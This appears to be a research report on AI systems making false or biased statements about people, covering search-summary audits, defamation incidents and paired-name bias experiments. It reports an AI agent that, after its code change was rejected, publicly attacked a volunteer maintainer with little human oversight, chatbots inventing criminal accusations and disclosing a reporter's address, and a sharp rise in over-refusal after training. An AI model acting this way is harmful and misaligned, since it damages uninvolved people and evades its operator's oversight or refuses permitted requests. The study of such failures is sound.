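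Some of the good result may come from a general tendency to refuse. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound risky but are mostly harmless, the smaller Apertus model refused 7.6% of prompts before the last stages of training and 81.5% after them. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. A model that refuses this often may decline questions about private people without being any better at recognising which facts it lacks. Those refusals protect the people just as well, but only until a developer retrains the model to refuse less often.

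### AI search summaries

The best-known audit of AI search summaries in 2026 covered general knowledge. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google’s AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the summaries were correct in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% were correct in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

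Oumi also checked whether the pages Google linked to supported its answers, and the newer model did worse. The share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Combined with the accuracy results, this means the share of searches that gave a correct and fully supported answer fell from about 54% to 40%. Facebook was the second most common of the 5,380 sources cited, and Reddit was the fourth. Google said the study had "serious holes", and SimpleQA's questions may well differ from what people usually search for. That difference would weaken the 91% accuracy figure more than the comparison between the two rounds, because both rounds used the same benchmark.

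*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an academic audit from March and April of that year, found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. This figure looks much lower than Oumi's, but the audit counted single claims and Oumi counted whole answers. If a summary made seven independent claims, each with an 11% chance of lacking support, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The match with Oumi's figure is a coincidence, since the two projects used different searches and methods, but the calculation shows how much the choice of unit matters. The whole answer is the more relevant unit for the person described, because one false sentence can be enough for them to lose a tenancy.

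An unsupported claim may be true, but a careful reader can't check it, and if it is false, the person it describes can't find out where it came from. Tests of support can also miss mix-ups between people. The summary that confused the two Joanne Pratts would pass such a test if it linked to the newspaper story, because the story does contain the claim. Catching the error would require a test using pairs of people who share a name, with a marker who knows which one the searcher meant.

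### Whether some groups get more errors

The evidence on this is thin. The clearest difference is between languages in the Apertus tests, and it extends beyond defamation. In Serbian, the same models were also less reliable at warning users about harmful health advice and refused fewer requests about weapons. Safety training that carries over poorly to languages with less text is therefore a likelier explanation than a quirk of the lawsuit prompt, but one such language isn't enough to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the risk of being defamed would differ by nationality, because people mostly ask about a Serbian plumber, for example, in Serbian.

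In theory, models should make more errors about people whose facts appear only once in the training text, but the PersonQA results don't break down errors by prominence, gender or nationality. OpenAI compared o3's replies to users with typically male and typically female names, such as Brian and Ashley, to look for harmful stereotypes. Because the names belonged to the users, that test can't show whether a model invents more about women than about men. Hiring experiments also vary the name, but they measure how a model evaluates an applicant, not whether it makes factual errors.

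To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, researchers would need about 700 questions on each group of people, and more if several questions concerned the same person. Comparing two genders across five nationalities involves ten groups, so it would take about 7,000 questions. That is feasible for well-documented people but much harder for private individuals.

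### People without a public record

To score a model's statements about a person, testers have to know the right answers. PersonQA relies on publicly available facts and FActScore on notable people, so both favour people a model has had a chance to learn about. A nurse or a tenant with a thin public record is harder to include, and researchers who compiled a private file on each would create a privacy problem. Existing benchmark scores therefore probably overstate how much models know about private people. Whether they also understate how often models say false things depends on how readily a model declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar. The invented lawsuit test partly avoids the need for background facts, because the tester needs to know only that there was no lawsuit.

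It is also one of the few tests aimed at the errors that do the most damage. PersonQA, like the theory, gives every error the same weight. The GPT-5 card separates major errors from minor ones in ChatGPT conversations and reports 78% fewer responses with a major error than for o3, but that figure covers all topics and doesn't single out accusations. Weighting errors by damage could easily reverse a ranking. If two of the first model's 12 wrong answers in the example above were invented convictions, and all 35 of the second's were wrong graduation years, most people would rather have the second model describe them.

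## Incident reports: false accusations and their consequences

Benchmarks count false statements about people but don't track what happens after someone reads one. Evidence of those consequences comes mainly from news coverage and the subjects' own accounts. Five cases are well documented, although no court is known to have ruled on the accusation itself. The people accused were a law professor, a musician, a mayor, a court reporter and a volunteer programmer.

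### Fabrication: Jonathan Turley

In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. According to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023), he got five, and three appeared to be false. In one of those three, a former student accused Jonathan Turley of Georgetown University of making suggestive comments and trying to touch her on a class trip to Alaska. The example included a quotation attributed to a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018.

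There was no such article and no such trip. Turley is a real law professor, but he didn't work at Georgetown, and he said nobody had ever accused him of harassing a student. The demand for five quoted examples probably made the fabrication more likely, since it left little room for an answer with fewer. The Post did find one article from that month that mentioned Turley. In it he discussed a former student, Michael Avenatti, who had become an adult-film actress's lawyer. Nobody has shown a connection between that article and the false accusation.

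The first known reader was Volokh, who was testing the chatbot and didn't believe the answer. He emailed Turley, who called the experience "quite chilling" and described it in an opinion piece for USA Today. When the Post's reporters later asked two chatbots Volokh's question, the free version of ChatGPT declined to answer. Microsoft's Bing, which searched the web, repeated the accusation and cited Turley's opinion piece among its sources. This was only one query, but it shows how a public denial can give a search-based model a document containing both the name and the accusation.

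OpenAI told the Post that it was working on accuracy and tried to be open with users about errors. Later that April, according to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre (2023), ChatGPT was saying it knew of no such reports about the professor. By November 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, ChatGPT reportedly had a filter that blocked prompts containing any of several names, including Turley's. Such a filter also blocks questions about everyone else with the same name.

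### Mix-up: Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known Canadian fiddler, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia on December 19, 2025. The chief cancelled the performance shortly before the date. Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* quotes the reason MacIsaac received: "your past criminal convictions". He had no convictions of the kind the chief meant. A Google AI Overview had listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and had said he was on the national sex offender registry.

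MacIsaac told the Canadian Press (Lethbridge Herald, 2025) that the material came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. In *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*, Godin places the other man in Newfoundland. If only the surname matched, this was a cruder error than confusing two women named Joanne Pratt. Someone who opened the original articles could have seen that they were about a different man, but the summary had combined the two men.

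The readers in this case had a decision to make. According to MacIsaac's court filing, as described in the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), community members complained and the concert was cancelled. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly. This is the strongest evidence of harm among the five cases because the people who made the decision acknowledged the mistake, so the evidence doesn't rest on his word alone. The known loss is one concert. MacIsaac also worried about what might have happened if a border officer had read the same summary.

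MacIsaac said in December that Google had apologised, but in a later filing he said that it had neither apologised nor admitted responsibility, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Particle News also reports a Google statement that AI Overviews change often and that the company uses errors to improve them. MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million and ended the suit on July 29, before any court had tested his claims. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice ending the suit gave no reason and that neither side answered questions. He may have settled privately or given up.

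### Role reversal: Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau

A model can also wrongly attribute a crime to someone who had an innocent role in the case. This kind of mix-up can happen even when the people involved don't have similar names.

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had exposed a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of the country's central bank and received an official commendation for his courage, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024). ChatGPT falsely stated that he had pleaded guilty to conspiring to bribe a foreign official and had gone to prison, according to Burykin (2023), in *A Victorian mayor is suing ChatGPT for defamation*. Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that Hood heard about the
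claim from members of the public, so at least a few of his constituents had read it. That is worrying for an elected official, though none of the reports mentions a lost vote or job.

Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and threatened to sue. Accounts differ on how the matter ended. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that the parties had quietly settled a lawsuit, and that Hood's lawyer confirmed OpenAI had agreed to remove the false content. Hood said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo Australia that he never went to court. Both accounts could be true if the parties settled a claim that he had threatened but not filed. He told The Courier that cost was "a huge factor", since a case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also doubted that he could show how many people had read the statement.

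The correction differed between versions of ChatGPT. Drawing on the Canberra Times, the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), which sells reputation services, states that OpenAI changed what the newer version wrote about Hood, while the older version returned an error message when asked about him. His name was later on the list of reportedly blocked names.

Martin Bernklau, who had spent years reporting from German courtrooms, typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 to see how it would describe his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on the widowed. Those descriptions belonged to defendants in trials he had covered. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*,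 Copilot added that he had confessed in court and was remorseful, and it supplied his full address, his phone number and, on request, directions to his home. The correct address is arguably the most dangerous part, because anyone who believed the accusations could use it to find him.

The likely explanation is similar for both men. Hood's name appears in articles about bribery, and Bernklau's is the byline on many articles about violent or dishonest people, few of which describe him. A model that has learned to associate a name with a crime, but not who did what, will tend to cast the named person as the offender, the most common role in a crime story. This fits the theory's prediction that partly familiar names are at most risk, though it is inferred from the outputs, not from examining either model. Heise online points out that judges and lawyers could be exposed in the same way. Victims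 and witnesses presumably could be too.

Bernklau is the only person known to have read Copilot's accusations before he made them public, so the reports show distress and a breach of privacy, but not that anyone made a decision against him because of the accusations. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because they did not consider any real person to be the author. The accusations disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later. Landes, in *Microsoft’s AI Falsely Accuses Reporter of Crimes*, reported that Bernklau was suing Microsoft. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, says only that his attempt at legal action "initially failed".

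### Attack by an agent: Scott Shambaugh

The text about Scott Shambaugh was hostile from its first line, whereas nobody asked ChatGPT or Copilot to damage anyone in the earlier cases. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, a language model running in software (here OpenClaw) that lets it use websites and publish text without a person approving each step. Matplotlib's rules require a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

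The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes how the agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and used them to portray him as a hypocrite. It published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". According to Willison (2026), the agent also linked to the post in the public discussion of the rejected code and later posted an apology.

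A fact-checker would have found less to correct here than in the other cases. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, the post opened by complaining that the rejection had nothing to do with the quality of the code, and at the time that was roughly true. (The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.) Shambaugh disputed some of the claims, but much of the damage came from evaluative descriptions of real events.

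The agent's post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to the post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. The fraction is rough because it is his impression of his own critics, but it is believable that people who read only one side tended to accept it. He reports no lost work, though he spent hours that day writing a public answer. He considers himself an unusually well-prepared target because he recognised at once that the author was an AI agent and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files.

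Within days of the AI-written attack, Ars Technica, a news site that readers had reason to trust, covered the story and attributed to him several sentences he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI-generated and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised.

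It remains unclear how much a person directed the attack. Shambaugh (2026) published an anonymous explanation from the agent's operator in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog often about its work, and usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering an attack on Shambaugh and said they hadn't read the post before it went up, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. This denial is weak evidence because the operator was anonymous and had an obvious reason to deny responsibility. The activity log is better evidence. The post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which no human would keep up. That shows that software was doing the work, but somebody could still have given it a hostile instruction at the start.

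The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Hood, by contrast, knew which company to send his letter to.

### How cases enter the databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event under one number. Turley's case is Incident 506, Bernklau's is Incident 770 and Shambaugh's is Incident 1373. An ordinary entry apparently needs a report published elsewhere, because the database explicitly exempts "variants", which share the causes, harms and AI system of an incident it already lists. It groups variants under the earlier incident, so if ChatGPT had accused a second law professor in the same way, the total number of incidents might not have changed.

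The number of reports per entry is no better a measure of harm. Shambaugh's entry has six reports, four of which are his own blog posts, while Turley's has three.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate incident monitor. Its entry on MacIsaac, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated, so the entry itself includes model-written text about a named man. The summary and the explanation of why the case counts as an incident both present the harm as established. The cancelled concert supports that here, but researchers who count such entries should check the underlying reports and any later developments. MacIsaac, for example, dropped his suit less than three months after the entry's date.

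### The cases that don't become news

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists. The MacIsaac case shows that readers sometimes trust AI summaries and that a wrong answer can have consequences offline. The cases also reveal routes to harm that a benchmark would miss, such as Turley's denial being cited as a source for the accusation.

Incident reports can't establish how often false accusations occur. Before a newspaper can report one, the subject has to learn of it and be willing to repeat it in public, and a journalist has to find it interesting. If one subject in ten finds out, one in ten of those goes public, and half of those get coverage, each published case represents 200 accusations. If only one subject in a hundred finds out, it represents 2,000. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the number of published cases is compatible with almost any total.

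The selection also favours people who can answer publicly and errors that attract attention. All five subjects had some public role and an audience or professional network that helped them to answer, and most of the accusations were lurid. A chatbot that describes a competent nurse as "adequate" won't make the news, so incident reports are nearly useless for studying evaluative wording in references. They also can't show who is most at risk. All five subjects are men, but the cases were picked by newsworthiness, so they aren't evidence of whether models accuse men more often than women.

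The subjects found out about the accusations in haphazard ways. Turley got an email from another lawyer, Hood heard from local people, and Bernklau happened to look himself up. Shambaugh could follow a link in a discussion he was already part of. MacIsaac knew only because the chief told him why his concert was cancelled. If the chief had said instead that the date no longer suited, MacIsaac would still have lost the concert, but there would have been no apology, lawsuit or database entry.

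## Experiments on reference letters and on summaries of reviews and case notes

Paired-name tests can detect shifts in evaluative wording that incident reports miss. Most experiments so far have used reference letters, and some change the subject's stated gender or race as well as the name.

### The first letter experiments

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had language models write reference letters in two ways. In the first, ChatGPT received only a bare description, such as a 22-year-old female student at UCLA named Kelly. In the second, which was closer to what a referee does, the researchers made male and female versions of Wikipedia biographies and had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, turn them into letters. With this second method, ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228.

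The main measure was agency, which later studies also use. Agentic language describes people as leading, deciding and achieving ("a natural leader"), while communal language describes them as warm, helpful and cooperative ("a joy to work with"). Both are praise, but Wan and colleagues cite research on human-written documents suggesting that agentic language makes applicants seem more hireable.

For the bare descriptions, they counted words from nine lists in 120 letters and reported odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means a list's words were equally common in men's and women's letters, and a higher ratio means they were more common in men's. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 1.00 for professional words and 0.91 for communal words. These are small differences in a small sample. The request also stated the subject's gender, which could affect the wording more than a name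 alone.

For the letters written from biographies, software classified each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. With both models, men's letters were more formal, more positive and more agentic than women's, although two of the six differences were weak enough to be chance. The difference in agentic language was the clearest. Its t statistic (the difference divided by its margin of uncertainty) was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance.

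With thousands of letters, however, even a small gap can produce a large t statistic. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men, a t statistic of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations. In a random pair of letters, one about a man and one about a woman, the man's would be more agentic about 58% of the time. The paper's examples are more striking because the researchers chose them by hand. Given the same biography, ChatGPT called a female performer "great to work with" and a male one "a standout in the industry".

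Wan and colleagues also asked whether invented content makes the gap worse. They used a program to compare each sentence with the biography and mark it as a hallucination if the biography didn't support it. This method also flags sentences that aren't fabrications, such as a remark that someone is a joy to work with, which no biography could establish. The researchers then tested whether the unsupported sentences were more formal, positive and agentic than the full letters for men, and less so for women. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were more formal and positive for men, and less agentic for women. The researchers conclude that hallucination amplifies gender bias.

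The results don't support that conclusion. Each test was one-sided, and the tests that failed had p-values of 0.99 or 1.00, so the difference ran strongly the other way. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences were therefore less agentic, more formal and more positive for both men and women. The models may simply write filler this way, whoever the letter is about. To show amplification, the researchers needed to compare the gender gap in the unsupported sentences with the gap in the rest of the letter.

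In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for reference letters, changing only the name in each request. Research assistants typed the requests one at a time, using 200 historically male or female names, and collected 1,400 letters. The requests ranged from a reference for a research position to one for a "kind colleague award". With four of the six requests, letters for female names contained more communal or doubt-raising language. Agentic and achievement words were more common for men with some requests and for women with others, so a gap in one kind of letter may reverse in another.

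*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) varied the user's name instead, which matters because people sometimes draft their own references. Apart from pronouns, the only difference it lists for letters is a more personal tone for users with female-sounding names. Those users' letters fitted that description better in 52.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

### Race and a better measure of agency

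In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) built a more accurate program for measuring agency than the one used in 2023. It classified 91.7% of test sentences correctly, compared with 66.5% for the older program and 46.7% for matching words against lists. ChatGPT had rewritten the test sentences to sound agentic or communal, so the new program may do less well on ordinary letters.

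Their score is the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. A 20-sentence letter with 14 agentic and 6 communal sentences scores 70 − 30 = 40. They gave 5,400 requests to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to small versions of two open models, Mistral and Llama 3. Each request stated the subject's race and gender and asked for a biography, a reference letter or a student's review of a professor.

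All three models tended to describe men more agentically than women. In the letters, White subjects had the highest scores and Black subjects the lowest. In ChatGPT's and Llama 3's professor reviews, Black women had the lowest scores. In Mistral's letters, men outscored women by 4.4 points among Black subjects and by 10.9 points among Asian subjects. If a letter has 20 sentences, changing one from communal to agentic raises its score by 10 points, so the larger gap amounts to about one sentence per letter.

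Wan and Chang summarise bias as the variance of scores between groups. In ChatGPT's letters, the variance was 43.6 for gender and 8.0 for race, but in Llama 3's professor reviews it was 68.3 for gender and 85.5 for race. The scores also depend heavily on the wording of the request. When they added one sentence telling ChatGPT to show no bias, the gender variance in its letters fell to 3.2 and the race variance rose to 51.4.

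The paper's claim that models show more gender bias than people is weaker. Wan and Chang couldn't find a large public collection of human-written letters, so they used the ChatGPT and Alpaca letters from 2023 instead. For letters, they were comparing models with models. Their professor reviews came from real students, but the students were describing particular people they knew, while the models had only a name, a department, a race and a gender.

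### Whether newer models show the same gaps

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in October 2025. They wrote 30 requests for letters recommending applicants for orthopaedic surgery training, and sent each one twice, once for "Hannah" and once for "Eric". The gap in agentic words had almost disappeared, with these words making up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's. Communal words made up 0.88% and 0.86%.

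Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the letters contain systematic gender differences. The women's letters had more auxiliary verbs, communication words and personal pronouns. When the researchers called every applicant "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, those differences disappeared, and the women's letters had more "prosocial" words instead. The two rounds involved 60 comparisons, not counting openly gendered words. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant by chance, so finding four is weak evidence of a pattern.

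The study found no agency gap, but that result is not conclusive either. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, roughly twice the size of ChatGPT's gap in 2023.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) used Wan and Chang's program on a larger sample, of career plans rather than letters. Llama 3.3 wrote 400 plans for men and 400 for women from matched biographies. On average, 61.0% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 59.1% of those about women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers had told the model to go by experience and skills and to avoid gender stereotypes, so the result doesn't show how the model would write without those instructions.

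The researchers also tested what happens when a person writes the final text, as a referee would. Each of 123 students wrote a career plan for a man or a woman. Some had no AI help, some worked with the neutral assistant, and some worked with one that had secretly been told to follow gender stereotypes. Without AI, the plans for men were 11.7 percentage points more agentic than those for women. The gap was 3.2 points with the neutral assistant and 24.2 with the biased one. With only about 40 students per group, the first two figures are too close to show that neutral help reduces bias. The effect of the biased assistant is much clearer, and it came from less agentic writing about women. The biased assistant produced a gap of 34.3 points when it wrote alone, so the students kept most of its slant. Referees who edit a model's draft may also remove only some of its bias.

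There is less recent evidence on race in letters. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that ChatGPT's letters varied with details such as the applicant's last name, but it gives no figures. Gender gaps have probably shrunk since 2023, but the newer studies are too small, or too different from the older ones, to establish by how much.

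### How readers respond to the letters

Readers did not have to choose between applicants in any of these experiments, so the results don't show whether the wording changes decisions. A slightly warmer, less forceful letter might make no difference to a strong candidate but still keep someone from getting a place in a close contest.

In a small study, readers rated AI-written reference letters higher than human-written ones. For *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write a letter for each of seven applicants for training in family medicine, using qualifications from the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members rated these letters and two human-written ones per applicant, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The AI letters averaged 4.14 out of 5 and the human ones 3.29.

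Faculty ratings differed much more between stronger and weaker applicants for the human letters than for the AI letters. The human letters averaged 3.63 for the applicants whom the programme had scored higher before interview and 2.85 for the others, while the AI letters averaged 4.13 and 4.17. The faculty were rating the quality of the letters, not the applicants, and there were only seven applicants. But if the result holds, a strong applicant whose referee uses a model could lose the advantage of a strong reference, even if the model treats every name alike.

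Hiding applicants' names would not fully prevent gender from influencing readers. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that language models could guess the applicant's gender from real letters with up to 68% accuracy after the researchers neutralised names and pronouns. The models still did better than chance after the researchers removed other words that hinted at gender.

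### Staff reviews

A flawed staff review can affect a person for years, because employers use it to decide on pay, promotion and redundancy. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks*, a lawyer for employers warns that every later decision then "inherits that bias".

The largest experiment concerns call-centre workers. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave 3,000 real call transcripts to 18 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each worker, such as whether they had greeted the customer, and wrote coaching notes. The researchers then changed details they considered irrelevant to performance, such as the worker's name, a mention of a screen reader, or the strength of an apology. The answers flipped in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons.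 Even at the lower rate, about one answer would change for a worker assessed on 20 questions.

Those figures don't show whom the flips hurt, because a flip in a woman's favour counts the same as one against her. Some flips may also be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. And an employer could reasonably think a warmer apology is better service. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells software for this kind of assessment, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

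Information about a worker's past performance had the largest effect, with flip rates of up to 16.4%, so an old score could influence the assessment of a new, unrelated call. In the example of Joanne Pratt, the mix-up over her licence could do similar damage by affecting how a model reads the rest of her file.

IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) summarises research by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka, who found that models, like managers, tend to be "too nice" in subjective reviews. When the models had objective performance data, they were significantly more accurate than people. An employer that wants fair reviews should therefore give the model records of the work as well as a manager's impressions.

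Overly generous feedback can harm the person who receives it, especially if some groups get more of it than others. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback on students' writing, describes earlier research in which teachers overpraised minority students and withheld useful criticism for fear of appearing racist. An employee whose reviewer did the same would get a pleasant review but learn little about how to earn a promotion.

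### Summaries of care notes

Social workers use case notes to judge how much support an older person needs, so a reassuring description can lead to less support. Some social workers now read a model's summary instead of the full record. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, tested whether such summaries change with the person's gender.

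Rickman took descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and used Llama 3 to make a version of each with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in length, and any text that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, dated from 2019. The others were small versions of Llama 3 and of Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

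The older models showed some differences between men and women, Llama 3 showed no significant ones, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health words and 8% more mental-health words for men. It called men "unable" to do things 373 times and women 276 times, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

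The women's summaries mostly left information out or made it vaguer, and almost never invented any. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases across all four models where a summary used a term that was not in the original notes. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have passed nearly all of the women's summaries.

On the usual measures of tone, Gemma's summaries of men's notes were more negative than its summaries of women's. The negative summaries are probably more useful in this setting because they make the need for care clearer, so the more positive tone may not benefit women. The tools that measure tone are also unreliable. Two of them barely agreed (a correlation of 0.09), and Rickman rejected a third because it gave different scores to texts that differed only in gender. Studies of reference letters that use software to judge tone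 or agency could have the same problem.

Rickman didn't test whether social workers would allocate less care after reading Gemma's summaries. They plausibly would, but a social worker normally also visits the person, which could correct a misleading first impression.

The small Llama 3 that showed no gender differences in Rickman's study was the most biased of the three models in Wan and Chang's. One likely reason is that Wan and Chang gave it little more than a name and demographic details, so it had to make up the rest, while Rickman gave it up to 500 words of notes. Detailed material doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as Gemma's summaries show, and Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text.

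### Summaries of reviews

A summary of a dentist's reviews, like a care summary, can leave things out or make them vague. None of the experiments above tested this, because Wan and Chang's models wrote professor reviews from scratch rather than summarising real ones. Rickman's method would work well here. A researcher could put the same 50 reviews under a man's name and a woman's, and check which complaints and compliments remain in each summary.

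Tests on product reviews can partly show how models will summarize reviews of people. If a model makes summaries of kettle reviews more positive than the reviews themselves, or drops complaints that only a few buyers make, it will probably do the same with reviews of dentists. But product tests can't show whether a summary changes when the subject's name suggests a different gender or race. They are also a weaker guide to how summaries affect readers' choices, because people usually take more care in choosing a dentist than a kettle. A popular kettle may have thousands of reviews and a dentist only 30, so a single review meant for another practice would be about 3% of the dentist's total.

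Even a faithful summary can be unfair if the reviews are. Wan and Chang found that real students' reviews described male professors in more agentic terms than female professors. A model that summarised those reviews accurately would pass on the difference, and a paired-name test wouldn't detect it, because the bias would come from the reviews, not from the model's response to the name.

### Peer review

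Peer review, in which experts assess a research paper before a journal publishes it, lets researchers hold the work constant and change only the author. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini act as both journal editor and expert reviewer for ten papers. They varied the author's name and university on each paper, using 40 invented names and four real universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, and two less well-known public universities in the same states represented low prestige. The experiment produced 402,500 responses.

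The university affected the evaluations more than the name did. Papers from the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The reviewer's rate of recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely significant difference. Average differences by gender and race were at most 0.3%. However, women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and this difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

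Howell and colleagues also report that showing the author's identity cut rejections by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. This estimate is less certain than the total number of responses suggests, because each question had 80,000 responses with a named author but only 500 without one. A difference of 1.7 points among 500 responses is about nine rejections.

All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. A one-point difference in quality might matter more for a borderline paper. Howell and colleagues describe two other audits, one using more than 1,000 economics papers and the other testing nine models on machine-learning papers. Both also found that models favoured authors from elite institutions. In the machine-learning audit, some biases were faint in the models' scores but clearer in the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible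 score. A model can therefore give two people the same score even when it assigns more probability to higher scores for one of them.

Gender mattered far more when there was no paper to judge. Howell and colleagues gave a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, only an academic's name, field and university, and asked it to write a CV. The model gave tenure, a permanent post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. The real figures for full-time US faculty are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the model's rate was close for men but almost ten percentage points too low for women. A referee who gives a model four lines of notes leaves it a similar amount to fill in.

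## Experiments on job-applicant screening

When a model screens job applicants, it normally has a work history to judge as well as a name. Paired-name tests can show whether the name still affects the result. Economists ran similar tests on human recruiters long before language models existed, sending real employers invented applications under names that suggested a race or gender and counting which applicants heard back.

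### How human recruiters do

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points compared with a distinctively White one. Applicants with White names were therefore about 9% more likely to be contacted.

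Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) explain in *A Discrimination Report Card* that each applicant had a randomly chosen education and work history. The two applications in a pair therefore differed in more than the name, and the comparison is fair only on average over many applications. Two copies of the same résumé would presumably have made an employer suspicious. A model that judges each application separately can't detect the copy, so researchers can test it with résumés that differ only in the name.

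The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Men and women were equally likely to hear back overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies, which is larger than the average racial gap.

### Fourteen models and one-word answers

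In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this design to language models. They took 6,006 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. Each of 14 models acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to give each applicant a phone interview.

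Of 24,024 pairs of applicants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues say that this exceeds the gap among human recruiters, which they put at 1.6 points. However, the headline figure in the study of recruiters is 2.1 points, so the two gaps were about equal.

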